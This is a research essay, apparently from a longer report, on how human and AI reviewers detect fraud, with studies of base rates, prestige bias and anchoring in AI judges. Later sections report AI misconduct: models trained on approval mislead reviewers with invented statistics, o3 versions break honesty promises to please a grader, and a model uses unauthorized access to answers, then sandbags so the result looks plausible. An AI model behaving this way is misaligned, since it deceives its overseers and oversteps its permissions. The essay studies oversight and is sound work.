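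Letting a suspicious document pass can be reasonable when fraud is rare, but it becomes a mistake when, for example, the reviewer misjudges the harm that each kind of error would do. Reviewers may count the penalties they would face for a false alarm and leave out the losses of investors who rely on the accounts. They may also treat every flag as an accusation. If a flag only leads to a phone call to the customer, a false alarm does little harm, so the threshold for making the call should be far lower than the threshold for reporting a crime.

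Reviewers can also get the base rate wrong, and they tend to guess too low because they don't learn about the frauds they miss. Suppose 2% of documents are fraudulent, and the reviewer from the table correctly treats a miss as 20 times as costly as a false alarm. The best threshold catches 66% of the frauds. A reviewer who counts only those frauds would estimate the base rate at 1.3%, raise the threshold and catch fewer, which would lower the next estimate further. The hit rate eventually settles at about 51%, so the reviewer misses about half of the frauds instead of a third, even though no step involved an error of logic.

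The rule takes the evidence as given, so it doesn't cover giving up the search early. A short search can still be sensible, because it leaves more time for other files. But a reviewer who stops looking because nothing ever turns up will find nothing, whatever threshold they set for evidence.

### Planting test items

Making people search longer has mostly failed. Becker and colleagues review attempts in which experimenters made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, or split the image in half. None of these removed the effect. Adding a second inspector helped in one study but not in another.

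The effect did disappear when experimenters asked people which object most resembled the target, rather than whether a target was present. It returned when they also asked whether the chosen object really was a target. This suggests asking fraud reviewers to rank files by suspicion, then investigating as many from the top as the budget allows. Deciding where to stop would still require estimating the costs and the base rate.

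Another approach is to make targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets: short bursts of images with many targets, with feedback on each answer. The bursts also raised false alarms, which suggests that they made people more willing to report a target without making them better at spotting one. The 2013 experiment with new airport screeners included such a burst, and the screeners caught more threats afterwards, when threats were rare again.

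Many airports continuously test screeners with software that adds pictures of fictional weapons to the X-ray images of about 1–4% of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Buser found that these tests can reliably measure how well a screener detects real threats, but only with about 100 test images per person. She also cites a study in which about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Screeners can catch those by noticing that the picture looks fake, which doesn't help them detect real weapons.

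Becker and colleagues examined whether planted items also improve detection. In one experiment, people searched for two rare letters, T and O, and some saw only one of them in the planted tests. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's gaze toward shapes resembling the letter that was more common in the tests, but did not make them examine more of the image, which may explain the result. Planted items also helped when people received no feedback, so their main benefit probably came from making the letter seem more common.

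That is a serious limitation for fraud detection. An audit firm could use planted files to train its staff to find invented customers, while a client hid its debts in a way that no test file had used. A fraudster who knew what the tests contained would choose another method. The results come from students searching for letters. Weapons or frauds might share enough features for some of the benefit to carry over, but it isn't safe to assume so. Planting items is also not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

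### Does an AI reviewer expect fraud to be rare?

An AI reviewer that judges each document in a new conversation doesn't remember earlier ones, so its threshold cannot drift. It should catch the same share of comparable frauds whether fraud makes up 50% or 1% of its work. This would protect it from the low-prevalence effect, but not from a badly placed threshold. If developers tuned it on a test set in which half the documents were fraudulent, it could be like the reviewer above who flags 1,800 honest documents and costs more than no review.

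An AI reviewer's expectation of how common fraud is could come from its training, its instructions or earlier documents in the same conversation. If models use this information as people do, telling them that fraud is rare or showing them a long run of honest documents before a deceptive one should lower both their hit rate and their false alarm rate. An agentic judge might also stop opening files after the first few turn out to be sound, leaving it with less evidence as well as a higher threshold for flagging fraud.

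There is good evidence that instructions affect how often models flag deception. In the combined figures that Barkett and colleagues reproduce, models flagged far more messages, both lies and truths, once the prompt stated that half were lies. Buser's screeners also knew how common threats were, but their thresholds kept moving over the first 20 minutes, as if they had to experience the frequency before they fully adjusted to it. A model may only need to be told the frequency. However, half the messages were lies under both prompts, so the comparison shows the effect of stating a base rate, not of changing it.

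The prediction that AI reviewers miss more fraud when it is rare is still largely untested. Experiments in which the actual share of bad items differs provide limited evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested AI reviewers on two sets of answers, of which 49% and 24% were correct. One set was designed to be harder, so a difference in error rates could come from the difficulty as much as from the share of bad answers. Bad answers were also common in both sets, and they were ordinary mistakes with no attempt to deceive.

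A direct test would mix the same deceptive reports with different numbers of honest ones, so that 50%, 10% or 1% of the reports were deceptive. The model would judge each report in a new conversation, then judge all of them in a single long conversation. If its hit rate fell as deception became rarer, but only in the long conversation, the earlier reports would be the cause. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to slip 100 scans into a clinic's work, while a model could read thousands of reports in a day.

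The answer also affects how developers use AI reviewers to estimate how often other models deceive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship between the share of items that a reviewer passes and the true share of good ones. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, it becomes:

share passed = share honest × (1 − F) + share deceptive × (1 − H)

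Developers who have measured H and F on a test set can solve this equation for the honest share, but only if both rates stay the same in real use. Suppose the reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% on a balanced test set. In real use, where 1% of reports are deceptive, it flags reports less readily, and the two rates fall to 30% and 1%. It then passes 98.7% of the reports. Solving the equation with the old rates gives an honest share of about 115%, which is impossible and would at least alert the developers to the error. A smaller shift would give them a believable but wrong number.

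## Trusting documents that look sound

A reviewer's judgment of a document depends partly on how common they think fraud is and partly on how the document looks. A report with smooth prose, neat tables and a famous author can look sound before anyone has checked its figures. Surface plausibility is this appearance of soundness, whether or not the content is sound. A writer can often create it even when a claim is false.

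### What polish is evidence of

Surface plausibility comes from several kinds of cue, each of which readers have some reason to trust.

| Cue | Why readers trust it | How a deceiver can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Clear writing often reflects clear thinking | Have an editor or a language model rewrite the text |
| Confidence | People who know the facts tend to hesitate less | Leave out the doubts |
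| Formatting | People who are careful about layout are often careful about content | Use a good template |
| Citations | They let readers check a claim | Rely on readers not looking them up |
| Reputation | A respected author has more to lose | Borrow a respected name, or misuse one earned honestly |

Suppose 10% of reports contain a serious fault. Neat formatting appears in 90% of sound reports but only 30% of faulty ones, because people who make careless mistakes also tend to be careless about layout. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a neat report is faulty is

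(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 3.6%

It therefore makes sense for a busy reader to start with the untidy reports. But if the faulty reports are deliberate frauds, the people who wrote them may format them as neatly as anyone else. Both shares are then 90%, and the probability stays at 10%. Polish is evidence of care, so it helps readers judge whether a report is likely to contain honest errors, but it hardly helps them detect a careful deceiver. It is also becoming a weaker guide to honest errors, because a language model can give any author fluent, well-formatted text.

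Reputation is harder to fake. It takes years to build and a scandal can destroy it, so a respected author has less reason to cheat. It is also evidence about things a reader can't check, such as whether the measurements in a paper were ever made. But a reader who has recalculated a total learns nothing more about it from the author's name.

### Confident managers

Auditors often have to decide how much to trust a manager's explanation. Amble (2015), in *Pulling the wool over the auditors’ eyes*, describes an experiment by Jennifer Joe, an accounting professor at the University of Delaware, and her colleagues. They asked 67 senior auditors from major firms to audit an invented company with either a high or a low risk of misstatement. Its managers used either confident phrases, such as "I am absolutely certain", or hesitant ones, such as "I suppose".

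Managers' confidence affected auditors' decisions only at the high-risk company. There, auditors relied more on confident managers' explanations and chose fewer tests, of less reliable kinds. One might expect a skeptical auditor to do the reverse, and *Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, a dissertation on the same question, raised the possibility that auditors would treat confidence as a sign of deception at a company with weak controls.

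Joe argues that the auditors can't simply have mistaken confidence for competence, because confidence should then have swayed them at the low-risk company too. She suggests that auditors know they should ignore confidence, and that trying to ignore it keeps it in their minds. Jurors have a similar problem when a judge tells them to disregard something they have heard.

A simpler possible explanation is that auditors already plan less testing for a low-risk company, so a confident manager has less to talk them out of. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect at the low-risk company, because it had only about 17 auditors for each combination of risk and confidence. It varied the managers' wording and didn't measure whether auditors missed a lie.

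### Famous and unknown authors

In 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published the best-known study of prestige in peer review, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized an article. Nine articles went to full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in method.

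This looks like strong evidence that the original authors' names had helped, but Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original names. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions. If a second review were simply another draw at those odds, at least eight of nine articles would fail 44% of the time:

9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.44

Reviewers agree with each other to some extent, so articles that had passed review once should have done better than that. Still, unreliable reviewing could explain much of the result without any bias toward prestige. Some reviewers may also have found the articles' findings less new than they were two years earlier.

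*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison that earlier work lacked. It showed reviewers a real paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his, with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

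Smith's name also attracted more reviewers. *Pandora's Box*, a summary of the experiment, reports that 38.5% of researchers agreed to review when the invitation named him, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted because of Smith might have been his admirers, so the experimenters also randomly assigned the three versions to people who had agreed to review without seeing a name.

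Nobody knows which verdict on the paper was right. The editor already knows who wrote it and wants the reviewer's independent opinion of its content. A laureate's name is some evidence of quality, but it counts twice if the reviewer also gives the author credit for it.

### Prestige and planted errors

Reviewers might be kinder to famous authors because they read the work less critically, or because they forgive the flaws they find. Kanu Okike and colleagues tested this with a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, as Retraction Watch reported in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). The manuscript contained five subtle errors. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names of prestigious authors and the rest saw no names. The researchers predicted that reviewers who saw the names would find fewer errors, according to the trial's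 registration, MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*.

That prediction was wrong, as Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports no difference in the number of errors found. But 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. Those who saw the names also rated the methods higher, even though the methods were identical. In signal detection terms, prestige seems to have shifted the reviewers' threshold (how much they demanded of the paper) without changing their sensitivity (what they noticed in it).

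This conclusion is tentative because the experiment involved only one orthopedic journal, and because reviewers usually miss most planted errors anyway, which leaves little room for a name to make them miss more. By contrast, in the experiment that EASE summarized, a positive result made reviewers more likely to recommend publication and to miss errors.

Hiding authors' names is the obvious way to keep prestige from influencing reviewers, but it has had mixed results. In the *BMJ*'s eight-error experiment, it didn't help reviewers find more weaknesses. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomized trial, it raised the average quality of reviews from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, though the blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. Hiding names also doesn't reduce the influence of fluent prose or neat tables, which are part of the document.

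### Labels that change a model's choice

Language models don't need to skim, so if people rely on appearances only to save time, AI reviewers probably won't. But if the text and ratings that models learn from reflect this habit, labels and style will probably sway AI reviewers too.

In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues added fake references or decorative formatting to answers and found that this influenced both human and AI judges, to different degrees. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether models admit such influences. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts, either answers to factual questions or short stories, and gave a reason. Each text carried a made-up label about its author or date. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

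On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, so swapping them changed its choice in at least 30 of the 100 comparisons. Both models also tended to prefer texts labeled as written by a human to those labeled as written by a language model. In explaining their choices, they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

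*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and more labels. The table gives the results for short stories. Its first three columns of figures show how many percentage points more often a model chose the first story when that story had the favored label than when the labels were swapped.

| Model | New over old | Human over AI | Educated author over uneducated | Reasons that mention education |
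|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Gender and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect. The models responded instead to labels that people commonly treat as signs of quality, which fits the idea that they learned the habit from people.

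Some of these preferences are easier to defend than others. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so its label is somewhat relevant. But age doesn't make a short story worse, and the model was given the whole story. These models are also old, and newer ones may respond differently.

The stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced a verdict. With factual questions, the labels appeared much more often in Gemma's and Qwen's reasons, and education appeared in 76% of Qwen's. But the author's ethnicity also appeared in 25% of Gemma's reasons and 46% of Qwen's, although it had almost no effect on their choices. A supervisor who reads an AI reviewer's reasons could therefore miss a real influence and worry about one that had little effect.

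### From a changed score to a changed decision

When two texts are almost equally good, a slight preference for one label can reverse the choice between them, making the preference look strong. Scores show the size of the preference more directly.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with seven models that scored answers from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine test collections and changed only the presentation, to make the answers look better or worse. For example, they put the name of a strong model, GPT-4, or a weak one, GPT-2, in front of an answer. The table shows the average change in scores from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 5.84 without any cue. It leaves out cues that reported other reviewers' opinions, because deferring to earlier verdicts is a separate question.

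| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about how carefully someone revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Name of the model that supposedly wrote it | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Social group of the supposed author | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Unfavorable cues mattered more than favorable ones in all seven models. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, with average changes of +0.02 for favorable cues and −0.36 for unfavorable ones. The human reviewers of the laureate's paper did not show this imbalance. Compared with showing no name, showing the famous name lowered the share of rejections by 25 percentage points, and showing the unknown name raised it by 17. With these models, polish would help a deceiver mainly by preventing a document from looking careless or disreputable. The models would also rate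 an honest author's sound report lower if it were clumsily written.

The only favorable cue with a large effect was a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer. Like a manager's "I am absolutely certain", it provides no evidence. Telling the models to score strictly lowered their average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5, but they still responded just as unevenly to the cues.

Such a change affects a decision only if it moves a document's score across the cut-off for acceptance. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts everything that scores 7 or more. A document that moves from 3 to 4 is still rejected. But if the reviewer's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5.84 and a standard deviation of 1.5, raising every score by 0.78 increases the share of documents it accepts from about 22% to about 40%. With a cut-off of 9, the same rise increases the share from about 2% to about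 6%.

These figures are only illustrations, since real cues leave many scores unchanged and move others by several points. If the reviewer instead accepts a fixed number of the best documents, a cue that raises every score equally doesn't change which ones are accepted. Researchers planted the cues in these experiments, and there were no deceptive authors, so neither the scores nor the choices between texts measure how often a model would approve a deceptive document.

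### Finding an influence inside the model

Xu, Li and colleagues also looked for the influence inside three of the smaller models. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the states for the same answer with and without a cue, using cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points. The differences had a typical direction, v, for each kind of cue. They then altered the state h at one layer as the model scored other answers:

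h′ = h + αv

A positive α changed the scores of unaltered answers as if the cue were present, and a negative α returned the scores of answers that contained the cue almost to normal. Adding a random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result was not due to the disturbance alone. The researchers tested this on three unfavorable cues and note that the model might also use other internal routes.

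Such measurements could help where stated reasons can't. A simple detector based on the internal states predicted which scores a cue would lower, with an AUROC of 0.82 on kinds of questions it had not seen. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The method requires access to the reviewer's internal states, which developers have but most users of commercial models don't.

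### Noting a problem and accepting anyway

Sometimes a reviewer notices that a sound-looking document is flawed, and it still passes. In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon described in *Science* how he had sent versions of a fake cancer paper, under invented names from invented institutions, to 304 open-access journals. The paper claimed that a drug worked better at higher doses, but its graph showed no such pattern. The paper was deliberately deceptive, but it contained errors that a competent reviewer should have found easily.

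By the time Bohannon published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Most of the reviews he received dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers recognized scientific problems in 36 of the 304 submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon's hoax was a poor test of peer review in general. He sent nothing to subscription journals, so he couldn't show that open-access journals were worse, and many of the journals he targeted charged authors for publication and did little or no reviewing. The 16 acceptances are more instructive, because in each case someone had told the editor about the problems.

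AI reviewers can fail in the same way. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often noted integrity concerns in fabricated papers yet gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

Any review process that averages marks could accept a deceptive paper, even when reviewers doubt its soundness. Suppose a form asks for marks out of 10 on originality, clarity, importance, presentation and soundness. A paper with four marks of 9 and a 2 for soundness averages 7.6, which would pass a cut-off of 7. Clear writing can make up for a dull topic but not for invented data. A better form would treat a serious doubt about honesty as a reason to stop and investigate, whatever the other marks.

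### Writers trained on a reviewer's approval

Training can also make a language model's documents look sounder than they are, without anyone choosing that. Developers often have a model write many answers, have a reviewer (a person or another model) judge them, and then adjust the first model to produce more of the approved kind. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then approves 65% of the answers. Raising the share of correct answers to 80% would increase approval to 80%. Approval would also reach 80% if accuracy stayed the same but the wrong answers became convincing enough that the reviewer caught only 30% of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and on a hard task the second may be easier to learn. Producing convincing wrong answers doesn't require knowing that they are wrong, so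 they can mislead readers without being deception in the strict sense.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on predicted human approval. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, or 10 minutes to judge each computer program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another and from 30% to 48% for programs. Some answers supported a wrong choice with invented statistics, and some faulty programs were harder to read but passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

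In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the training program had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted approval never received the texts, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

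After they fixed these faults in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other tasks. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the earlier pattern of approval rising while accuracy fell did not reappear. Training on approval therefore doesn't always favor persuasion over truth. In the corrected version, the writer could find the right answer and the reviewer could check it, so being right was the better way to win approval.

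*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to seek the reviewer's approval itself. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, which included no safety training. They gave two copies of each version further training on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

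| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Because the copies learned opposite beliefs about the grader and the leaders, each had to side with one or the other, and the late version mostly sided with the grader. If a model had learned only that graders reward finishing, it might have assumed that the leaders wanted this too and complied to please them.

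The reviewer's standards can also matter a lot. The same late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But a model that is honest because it expects a reward may lie when it expects the reviewer to miss it. Højmark and colleagues did not test that case directly, and publicly released models go through safety training that these versions lacked.

They do cite an incident from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model adjusted its work to look believable. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The worse solution would have reassured a reviewer who distrusts results that look too good.

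## Deferring to earlier judgments

Reviewers often receive someone else's opinion along with the document. Auditors start testing with a fraud-risk assessment already in the file, and an AI reviewer that rates a revised answer may see the previous version's score. These opinions can mislead reviewers through anchoring, in which their judgment shifts toward a value or verdict they have already seen, and through confirmation bias, in which they gather or interpret evidence to fit a conclusion already suggested.

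Suppose last year's auditor expected $2 million of a company's customer debts to go unpaid. If this year's auditor is anchored to that figure, he might work out $5 million from the payment records, feel uneasy about the jump and settle on $4 million. An auditor with confirmation bias might instead sample mostly customers who pay on time, blame each late payment on a slow bank, and sincerely arrive at $2 million. A colleague could spot the anchored auditor's mistake because his working papers would still contain the $5 million, while the other auditor's papers would look fine.

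A weighted average is the simplest model of anchoring:

final estimate = w × earlier value + (1 − w) × own estimate

In the example, w is one third, since ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 5 = 4. An auditor who ignored last year's figure would have a w of 0.

### Auditors and the first number they hear

In a classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations (recounted in Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The anchors differed by 55 and the estimates by 20, so w was about 0.36, even though everyone could see that the number on the wheel was irrelevant.

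Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, looked for the same effect in auditors. They asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies that the big accounting firms audited, and asked others whether it occurred in more than 200. Both groups then gave their own estimates. According to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, those who heard the lower number gave estimates about a third as high as those who heard the higher one. Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes repeating the exercise in class, where the lower number roughly halves the estimates.

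The auditors may have taken the number as a hint, since a researcher who asks about 200 companies in 1,000 presumably thinks that 200 is possible. Whether or not they did, the effect matters for fraud detection because a reviewer's estimate of the base rate helps set the threshold for flagging a file. If a missed fraud does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, an auditor who believes that 1% of companies commit fraud needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.95 to flag a file, but one who believes the figure is 3% needs only 1.6. Two auditors who heard different first numbers could therefore disagree about whether to investigate the same file.

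Joyce and Biddle's auditors answered a question without examining any documents. Payne and Ramsay (2005) came closer to audit work in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*. They led some auditors to expect a low risk of fraud and others a moderate or high risk, and told a control group nothing. The auditors then judged how truthful the client was. Overall, those given a low assessment were less skeptical than the control group, and those given a moderate or high one were more skeptical. Among senior auditors, however, a high assessment made no difference. Senior auditors were also less skeptical than junior staff.

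Trusting a client more because it was rated low-risk is partly reasonable, since a careful risk assessment is evidence. But auditors make that assessment while planning, and their later testing is supposed to show whether it was right. If they believe management's answers because of the assessment, finding nothing suspicious doesn't test it. Payne and Ramsay measured only how much auditors believed the client, so their experiment doesn't show whether the less skeptical auditors would have missed a fraud.

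A language model has access to earlier reviews only if the prompt contains them, so an experimenter can control exactly which judgments it sees. If people defer to earlier opinions mainly to save effort, an AI reviewer that can check the facts should do so and disregard a false opinion. But models may have learned to defer by imitating human writing, or to accept whatever a prompt states by being trained to follow instructions. In that case, being able to check the facts will help much less.

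### Low scores that lower the next score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested anchoring in eight models. They used 20 answers of decent but not outstanding quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three different prompts. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. The second also stated that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 3.99. The researchers repeated each combination many times and obtained 185,271 valid scores.

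The answers never changed, so the scores shouldn't have changed either. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
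| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a low earlier score, though two of the seven lowered them only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B's change was too small to distinguish from zero, as were the last two models' changes in acceptance. The effect was much weaker for code review (−0.05 on average) than for the other kinds of answer (about −0.3).

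All the earlier scores were failing scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind a system that sends rejected answers back for revision, so an answer that passed would never be scored again. The experiment therefore can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one, which matters most when a deceptive document has already fooled one reviewer. The answers were also ordinary, not deceptive, and the earlier score was a planted cue.

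Two follow-up tests of GPT-4.1 suggest that the models were doing more than averaging. In the first, the model scored a summary. It gave 4.25 on average with no earlier score, and when there was one, its own score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the earlier score. The earlier scores averaged 2.475, so with a w of 0.267 the formula predicts

0.267 × 2.475 + 0.733 × 4.245 ≈ 3.77

The actual average was 3.82, which is a close match. The second test used a piece of creative writing, and the formula failed. GPT-4.1 gave the piece 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included an earlier score. The first digit was a 4 whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9, so the model may have been reacting to being told that someone had rejected the piece, and not to the earlier score itself. The experiment can't separate the two explanations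 because the third condition also added an attempt number.

### Earlier labels that block corrections

In many systems, a second model checks the first one's work solely to catch mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this setup on 441 items from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labeled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older model had matched their labels only half the time.

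GPT-4.1 then labeled the items again. Of the 222 items the older model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when it worked alone but only 25 when it could see the wrong label. This was a 48% drop in corrections, or about 10 percentage points as a share of the 222 errors. For the 219 items the older model had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label they had chosen. GPT-4.1 had labeled 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%).

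Giving an earlier label some weight can be reasonable. A model that is right half the time on a three-way choice does better than guessing, and GPT-4.1 had no indication that all the labels it was shown were wrong. But it was a poor second opinion even without the label, correcting fewer than a quarter of the errors, and showing it the label cut that share by about half.

### One false note to a judge that can check

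Scoring an essay is largely a matter of opinion, so a reviewer that is unsure might reasonably defer to someone else's judgment. An agentic judge has less reason to defer, because it can open the files and check whether the work is finished. Brown and colleagues tested four such judges on five sets of tasks, in which agents had organized files, changed databases, researched questions on the web, worked in a command-line terminal or fixed software bugs. Automatic checks determined whether each task had been done correctly.

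Each judge assessed every piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the work three more times with an added note, which stated that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no reasons. The main measure was how often the note changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

| Judge | Correct without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Correct if all notes are false | Correct if notes contradict every verdict |
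|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues put the effect at up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is close to the average for Opus. For individual pairs of judge and task type, it ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. The last column is higher than the one before it because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict can lead the judge to correct it.

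Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate with false ones, so skill at the task evidently doesn't ensure that a model will stick to its own judgment. Sonnet's resilience may partly reflect how the experiment was set up, because Sonnet had also produced the work in two of the five sets, and a model may be less likely to find fault with its own output.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are less easily swayed when an executable test can settle the question, as with bug fixes. Their figures fit this for Sonnet but not for GPT-OSS. The note overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts on bug fixes and 27% on web research, but 36% of GPT-OSS's on bug fixes and 6% on web research.

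### The database migration

One such reversal involved an agent that had correctly added 200 customer records to a company database, filling in certain fields as required.

Without a note, the judge counted the new rows, looked at the range of customer numbers, confirmed that the required fields were right and compared individual records with the original data. It passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99.

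When the judge had a note stating that an expert had verified the agent's failure, it ran the same kinds of check and got the same results. It wrote that the database evidence was clear. It then ran three more checks to try to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and these also favored the agent. In its final explanation, the judge acknowledged that the migration appeared successful but ended, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the work as failed with a confidence of 0.7, and its evidence included both the expert's opinion and the row counts that contradicted it.

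Was that unreasonable? Brown and colleagues describe the note as having no bearing on the right answer, which is true for the experimenters, who chose it to contradict the judge. The judge didn't know that. On average these judges were right only about three times in four. Suppose that good and bad work are equally common, that a judge is right 75% of the time and an expert 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the expert is right are

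(0.90 × 0.25) : (0.10 × 0.75) = 3 : 1

So a judge relying only on its average record should defer. But this judge had counted the rows, and if its confidence of 0.99 was justified, the odds that it was wrong become (0.90 × 0.01) : (0.10 × 0.99), or 1 to 11, so it should have kept its verdict. A sensible reviewer would try to find out which requirement the expert thought the agent had missed.

In another test, the judges sometimes deferred even to a note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought the agent might not have finished. That note overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert's note.

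### Over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation

To find out how judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had three models, including Opus itself, compare each failed review with the same judge's review of the same work without the note. They sorted the failures into three kinds.

The database case shows over-trust, where the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's failures and 75% of Opus's. The judge doesn't always abandon its conclusion openly. In a web research task, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't include the link. Without a note, the judge reasoned that the footnote implied the link and passed the answer. After a note that the work was incomplete, it treated the same footnote as a failure to provide the link. This happened in all three repetitions. The judge had found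 nothing new, so this is confirmation bias in how it read the evidence.

Hallucination means that the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders, but then decided that the agent had worked on a backup copy and that the real folder must be unchanged. The judge's own check had shown that the supposed backup was the folder under review.

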